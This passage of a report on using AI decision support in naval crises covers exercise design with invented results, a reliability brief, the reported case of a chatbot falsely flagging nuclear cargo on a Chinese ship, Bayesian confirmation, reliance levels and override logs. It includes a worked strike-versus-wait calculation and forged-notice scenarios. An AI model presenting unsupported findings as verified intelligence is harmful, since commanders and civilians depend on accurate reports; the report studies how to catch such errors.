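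The organisers should decide beforehand what counts as noticing the fault. Questioning the notice, asking how old the entry is, or reporting that the picture has frozen would count, but a remark that something feels wrong would not. They time each crew from when the fault first appears on its screen or in its messages. At the end, each crew gives an order and its reasons, and two officers who don't know which group the crew belonged to grade the decision. The decision needs its own grade because a crew can notice a problem and go ahead anyway, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts before Minab.

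The results might look like this, with invented numbers of crews out of 20:

| | No system | Current display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the false report | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Noticed the outdated record | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| Noticed the lost link within 10 minutes | 16 | 9 | 17 |
| Ordered a strike on the fish market | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Stopped the real landing ship in time | 12 | 18 | 17 |

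With these results, the current system would help crews when its information was right and harm them when it was wrong. The new display would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the harm, although it would help less with the forged notice, which carried a recent date. Without the control group, the navy would see only that five of 20 crews noticed the outdated record, and it might blame the officers even though 11 crews noticed the record without the software. The difference is uncertain with so few crews, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 54 percentage points.

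Average detection times can mislead. Suppose the five crews that noticed the outdated record while using the current display took four minutes on average, and the 11 that noticed it in the control group took nine. The system would seem to help people notice faster, but only because the average leaves out the 15 crews that never noticed. A safer measure is how many crews in each group had noticed after 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

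A fault in three crises out of four would also make the crews more alert than they would be on a real watch, where weeks may pass without a fault and people stop looking for one. The organisers can reduce this difference by placing the crises among several days of ordinary traffic that the software handles correctly, without announcing when a crisis will begin. They should also report each crew's first crisis separately, because a crew that has found one forged notice will look for another.

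The exercise needs its own copy of the database, with no connection to the live one. Otherwise somebody might save the forged notice as a real report, and the engineers might later train the system on pictures from the simulated crisis.

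## Deciding whether to rely on the system in a crisis

The navy can spend months on tests and exercises before a crisis, but in the crisis the commander has perhaps ten minutes and won't read a test report. Staff have to put the test results that matter on one page, next to the options they affect.

### A one-page brief

Assume that three checks have failed on the foggy morning in the small harbour. A port notice about a fuel delivery has no valid signature, nobody has confirmed the shed's database entry for three years, and the fog is too thick for the classifier's approval. With invented details, the brief might read:

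| Question | Answer at 06:40 |
|---|---|
| Which data are unverified? | The port notice. The warning that the ship may sail within hours rests on it alone. |
| When did anyone last check the records and the model? | The shed's entry, three years ago. The classifier, 41 days ago; its approval lapses in 49 days. |
| Which present conditions have testers never covered? | Visibility is 2 km. The tests stopped at 5 km. |
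| What has the system got wrong recently? | Of 180 labels that staff confirmed in the past 30 days, 11 were wrong. Seven were ferries labelled "landing ship". Another 40 ships are still unconfirmed. |
| Who can stop its use? | The watch officer, immediately and without asking anyone. |

The first answer is useful because it connects the unsigned notice to the deadline. A commander who read only "one document unsigned" would have to work out which part of the recommendation depends on that document.

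Ordinary software should fill in the dates, signatures and visibility from logs and sensors. The language model shouldn't write the brief, because it may leave out the same facts it left out of the summary. No one should combine the answers into a single reliability score, because a system could score 85% when its map is excellent but its strike option depends on a three-year-old record.

A large database always contains some expired entries, and a brief that listed them all would be useless. The software can select the relevant ones with the same leave-one-out test that the navy uses on retrieved documents. If the strike no longer ranks first when the shed's entry is removed, the brief should state the entry's age.

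### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that turned out to be false. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. They relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, who described this sequence:

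1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals.
3. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
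4. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out across the military.
5. Commanders planned an interception. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the danger of war is that source's judgment. The account of the preparations also rests on few sources. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes the detail about the boarding party to two of the four.

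Nobody has reported that an enemy poisoned the data. The sources described a chatbot's error that an analyst failed to notice, although no published investigation rules out interference. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not say where it was bound. It is unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or the government's own, but this may not matter much, because a former senior official quoted by Hindustan Times said the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

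Accounts of the second step differ. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes a chatbot that drew on signals intelligence in government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture of secret and public material. If the chatbot searched for the material itself, investigators need its retrieval log to learn what it read. An analyst who supplied the material would already have known what the sources were and could have reread them.

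The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. An official later neither confirmed nor denied the episode, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

### Which check would have caught the error

Before the report went out, a second analyst could have read the intelligence on the manifest and compared it with the sentence about nuclear components. The officials probably did something similar later, when aircraft were already in the air. The check would have worked best if the second analyst had written down what the cargo seemed to be before seeing the chatbot's answer.

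Filters for poisoned training data, tests in fog and reminders about old records would probably not have helped, since nothing in CNN's account points to the faults they address. Software could require every claim in a report to link to a passage in a source. This would make it quicker to compare claims with their sources, but a chatbot can link to a real passage that doesn't support its claim, so somebody still has to read the passage.

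CNN didn't report how the chatbot went wrong. If it invented the components, the comparison would have exposed the error at once. If the manifest listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, a second analyst might have made the same mistake, and only an expert on such equipment could have corrected it.

Converting the chatbot's conclusion into a standard report made the error harder to see, because officers are used to treating that format as a sign that an analyst has weighed the evidence. Commanders would have known what they were relying on if the report had opened with a line such as "a chatbot identified the cargo; nobody has compared this with the manifest."

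The finding was also improbable because few cargo ships carry nuclear weapons components. Even if the chatbot seldom reported such cargo by mistake, most of its reports of it could be false, as with the alarms about rare landing ships. The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about this ship, which would make the finding more likely to be true, but a report of nuclear cargo still needs stronger confirmation than a report of timber.

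A short delay would probably have done little harm. Cargo ships travel at roughly 25 km/h, so unless this one was about to reach a port, aircraft could have followed it for an hour while someone reread the intelligence. But The Indian Express reports that, according to intelligence officials who spoke to CNN, the rapid adoption of AI pushes analysts to produce and share information sooner. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That is the impression of a few people, and a force could test it by giving analysts of different ages the same faulty AI answers.

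Officials also told CNN that parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since asked for stronger standards. In a letter quoted by Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they write that standards should ensure that no intelligence report sent out contains errors made by AI. No standard can guarantee that, just as no standard can rule out errors made by people. But a force can require a named person to compare every claim behind a military operation with its source, and can check whether this was done.

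### Confirmation from a separate source

A commander who doubts a report will naturally ask for another one. How much the second report adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. For two independent reports, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times r_1\times r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how much likelier each report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

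Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that the shed is a military depot, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a report that is nine times as likely if the shed is a depot than if it isn't. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50% chance. A second report of the same quality from an independent source raises the chance to 90%. If the second report's writer copied the first, $r_2$ is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

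Copies are easy to miss because they can look very different. The language model's summary, the ranked option and an ally's morning bulletin may all mention a fuel depot. If they all took the fact from the database entry, the commander has only one analyst's observation from three years ago. Other commands could have copied the cargo ship finding in the same way, by repeating the analyst's report in their own bulletins. The staff should count only the original observations.

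Asking a second chatbot to read the same documents is only a partial check, because the two can agree even if the documents are false or three years old.

For the harbour, the staff could seek confirmation as follows:

- Use a different kind of evidence. A radar satellite can measure the ship through the fog, and the harbour master can walk over and look into the shed.
- Ask a neutral question. "What is in the shed?" is better than "Can you confirm the fuel depot?", because a busy person may simply say yes to the latter.
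- Verify who is answering. The staff should call the harbour master on a number from the navy's own directory, not one printed on the suspicious notice.
- Decide beforehand what to do if no answer arrives. Silence from the harbour master confirms nothing.

Photographs and recordings need the same care. Defense One (2026) quotes a special operations leader whose staff had played pranks on him with AI. He said people outside the inner circle probably couldn't have told the difference. A convincing picture of fuel drums in the shed is therefore weak evidence until somebody knows who took it and how it reached the navy.

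### Four levels of reliance

The commander doesn't have to choose between trusting the system and switching it off:

- Full use: the classifier's labels go straight into the options.
- Added confirmation: a label counts only once an analyst has confirmed it from the picture or another source.
- Search only: the labels decide which ships analysts examine first, and analysts then examine all the others as well.
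- No use: analysts work through the pictures without the labels.

Invented figures for a foggy morning show what each level costs. Say 100 ships lie along the coast and 10 are landing ships. In this fog, the classifier flags 7 of the 10 landing ships and 18 of the 90 others. Analysts recognise 80% of the landing ships they examine and mistake 10% of the others for landing ships. Five analysts take six minutes per ship, so they need half an hour for the 25 flagged ships and two hours for all 100. If their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the average results are:

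| Level of reliance | Landing ships found after 30 minutes | Landing ships found after 2 hours | Harmless ships wrongly flagged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| Added confirmation | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Search only | 5.6 | 8 | 9 |
| No use | 2 | 8 | 9 |

If the navy switches the system off, its analysts miss two landing ships in ten and have found only two after half an hour. Full use of the system finds the most ships early on but raises 18 false alarms. Added confirmation removes nearly all of these false alarms but misses more than four landing ships, because both the classifier and an analyst must now identify each ship.

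Search only is attractive in untested conditions because it does little harm if the classifier is useless. If its flags were random, analysts would still find two ships in the first half hour and eight after two hours, the same as without it. This advantage disappears if analysts stop after the flagged ships or let the labels influence them. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that some would, so the software could show them the pictures in the classifier's order but hide the labels.

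How far an officer should rely on the system also depends on the action. A mistaken drone flight wastes some fuel, and the operator can turn the drone around. The navy might therefore send a drone based on a label alone, ask for confirmation before it stops a ship, and refuse to use the same label for a strike. An officer who applies one standard to all three actions will be too cautious about the drone or too careless about the strike.

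### The decision about the harbour

At 06:40 the commander reads the brief. The strike option depends on the claims that the ship is a landing ship, the shed is a military depot, and time is short. Fog makes the ship's identification unreliable, the database entry for the shed is old, and the notice behind the claim of urgency is unsigned. This leaves nothing to justify a strike, so the commander rules out using the system's output for that option. Along the foggy part of the coast, the classifier may now be used only for search.

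The ship may still be dangerous, and waiting has a cost. A drone flight to settle the matter takes two hours. Suppose the staff put the chance that the ship is preparing an attack at 30%. If it is, there is a 20% chance that it sails before the drone reports. A patrol boat at the harbour mouth would stop it nine times in ten. The chance that waiting lets a landing ship through is then

$$0.30\times0.20\times0.10=0.6\%$$

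A strike now has a 70% chance of hitting a harbour where no attack was about to be launched. Even if a strike always prevented a real attack, striking would be the better choice only if letting a landing ship through were more than about 117 times as bad as wrongly bombing the harbour ($0.70/0.006$). Without the patrol boat, that threshold falls to about 12. The boat therefore helps the commander more than another hour of debate about the label would.

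The result changes with the estimates. If the ship were certain to sail before the drone reported, the figure would be about 23. If the chance of an attack were 60% instead of 30%, it would be about 33. Officers who disagree about these estimates may still agree on the patrol boat, so the staff should try several values before arguing over which is right. Whatever the result, a military lawyer has to judge separately whether a strike would be lawful.

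An enemy may have forged the unsigned notice to draw the navy's attention to this harbour, perhaps because the landing will be on the beach further north. The commander therefore sends only the boat and keeps the larger patrol ship where it can still reach the beach.

The morning might continue like this. At 06:50 the harbour master says by phone that the shed is a fish market and that nobody expects a tanker. This is only one source, and on a contested coast somebody could be pressuring the harbour master. At 07:10 the boat's crew sees cars driving off the ship's ramp and crates of fish outside the shed. The crew has not heard the harbour master's account, so its report counts as a second source, and the commander drops the strike.

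Each failed check needs its own repair. The security team finds out where the notice came from, the database's owner corrects the entry, and the classifier is used only for search until visibility is back to 5 km. Fixing one problem doesn't lift the restrictions caused by the others. If the fog cleared at 07:00, the classifier's label might become reliable again, but the shed's entry would still be three years old.

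### Who may override a warning

The Daily Beast and Outlook India report that a source told CNN there is "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire. Such guidance would include a rule about who may ignore a warning. Before Minab, senior commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old intelligence because they wanted to move quickly.

Reducing reliance on the system should be easier than increasing it. In the coastal navy, any watch officer can stop use of the classifier, but only the fielding authority can allow it again. A commander may override a warning for one target, but no one can change a record from unverified to verified just by ordering it. After an override, the display still shows the record as unverified so that the next officer doesn't mistake it for a checked fact.

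Ideally, the person who approves an override isn't also responsible for how many targets the force hits that day. An override could require the agreement of a second officer from outside the team that proposed the strike. A crew under fire can't wait for approval, so the second officer could instead review its decision within an hour.

For each override, the log should record:

- the exact warning, and the recommendation as it stood on the screen
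- the versions of the models and the database entries behind it
- who approved the override, when, and for what reason
- which other options the officer considered, and what confirmation the staff had asked for
- when the override ends
- what the target turned out to be

An officer's written reason for the decision should be specific enough for somebody to check later, such as "The ship opened fire on patrol boat 3 at 07:02." "Operational necessity" isn't sufficient, because an officer could write it every time.

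Staff can also use the log to check whether the warnings are useful. If officers overrode 40 warnings about old records last month and 39 of the records proved correct, the expiry dates may be too strict for that kind of record. If 10 of the 40 proved wrong, officers are overriding too freely. If all 40 approvals took less than a minute each, that would suggest nobody is considering the warnings.

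The log should also include operations that somebody stops in time. The public learned of the cargo ship months afterwards, from anonymous sources. One of them said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The senators want inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the ship case and the Minab case, and to look for failures that nobody has disclosed. Gulf News points out that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. An inquiry could settle what happened, but other analysts who use the same chatbot should get a warning before it finishes.

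### Keeping a manual fallback

Switching the system off is an option only if the staff can work without it. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Defense One (2025) that a good commanding officer knows a high-technology system might fail when it is needed. The officer should already know how to manoeuvre the ship when the missile doesn't leave its launcher.

One difficulty of working without a decision-support system is the volume of work. If 20 people using Maven really did work that once took 2,000, the same 20 could do only about 1% of it by hand. The coastal navy should therefore decide in advance which stretches of coast its analysts will watch, which ships they will examine first, and which operations the commander will postpone. Otherwise the staff will try to keep up their usual pace, and the error rate from the exercises will no longer apply.

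Skills also fade when people don't use them. Once a month, without notice, one team could work a full shift without the system's labels, summaries or rankings, while a second team uses the system to keep the coast covered. Testers would slip in 25 pictures of ships whose identity they have already confirmed. After a year they would have 300 scored cases, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 4.5 percentage points. Some of the drills should take place in fog and at night, because the commander is most likely to need the analysts' error rate in those conditions.

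A drill should also remove whatever would fail along with the software. Analysts who work without the classifier but still look up phone numbers on the same network haven't practised for a power cut. They need printed directories and charts, a radio, and a recent copy of the database that shows when somebody last confirmed each entry. Some entries will be out of date, so the staff should also practise checking them with people on site, for example by asking a harbour master what is in a shed.
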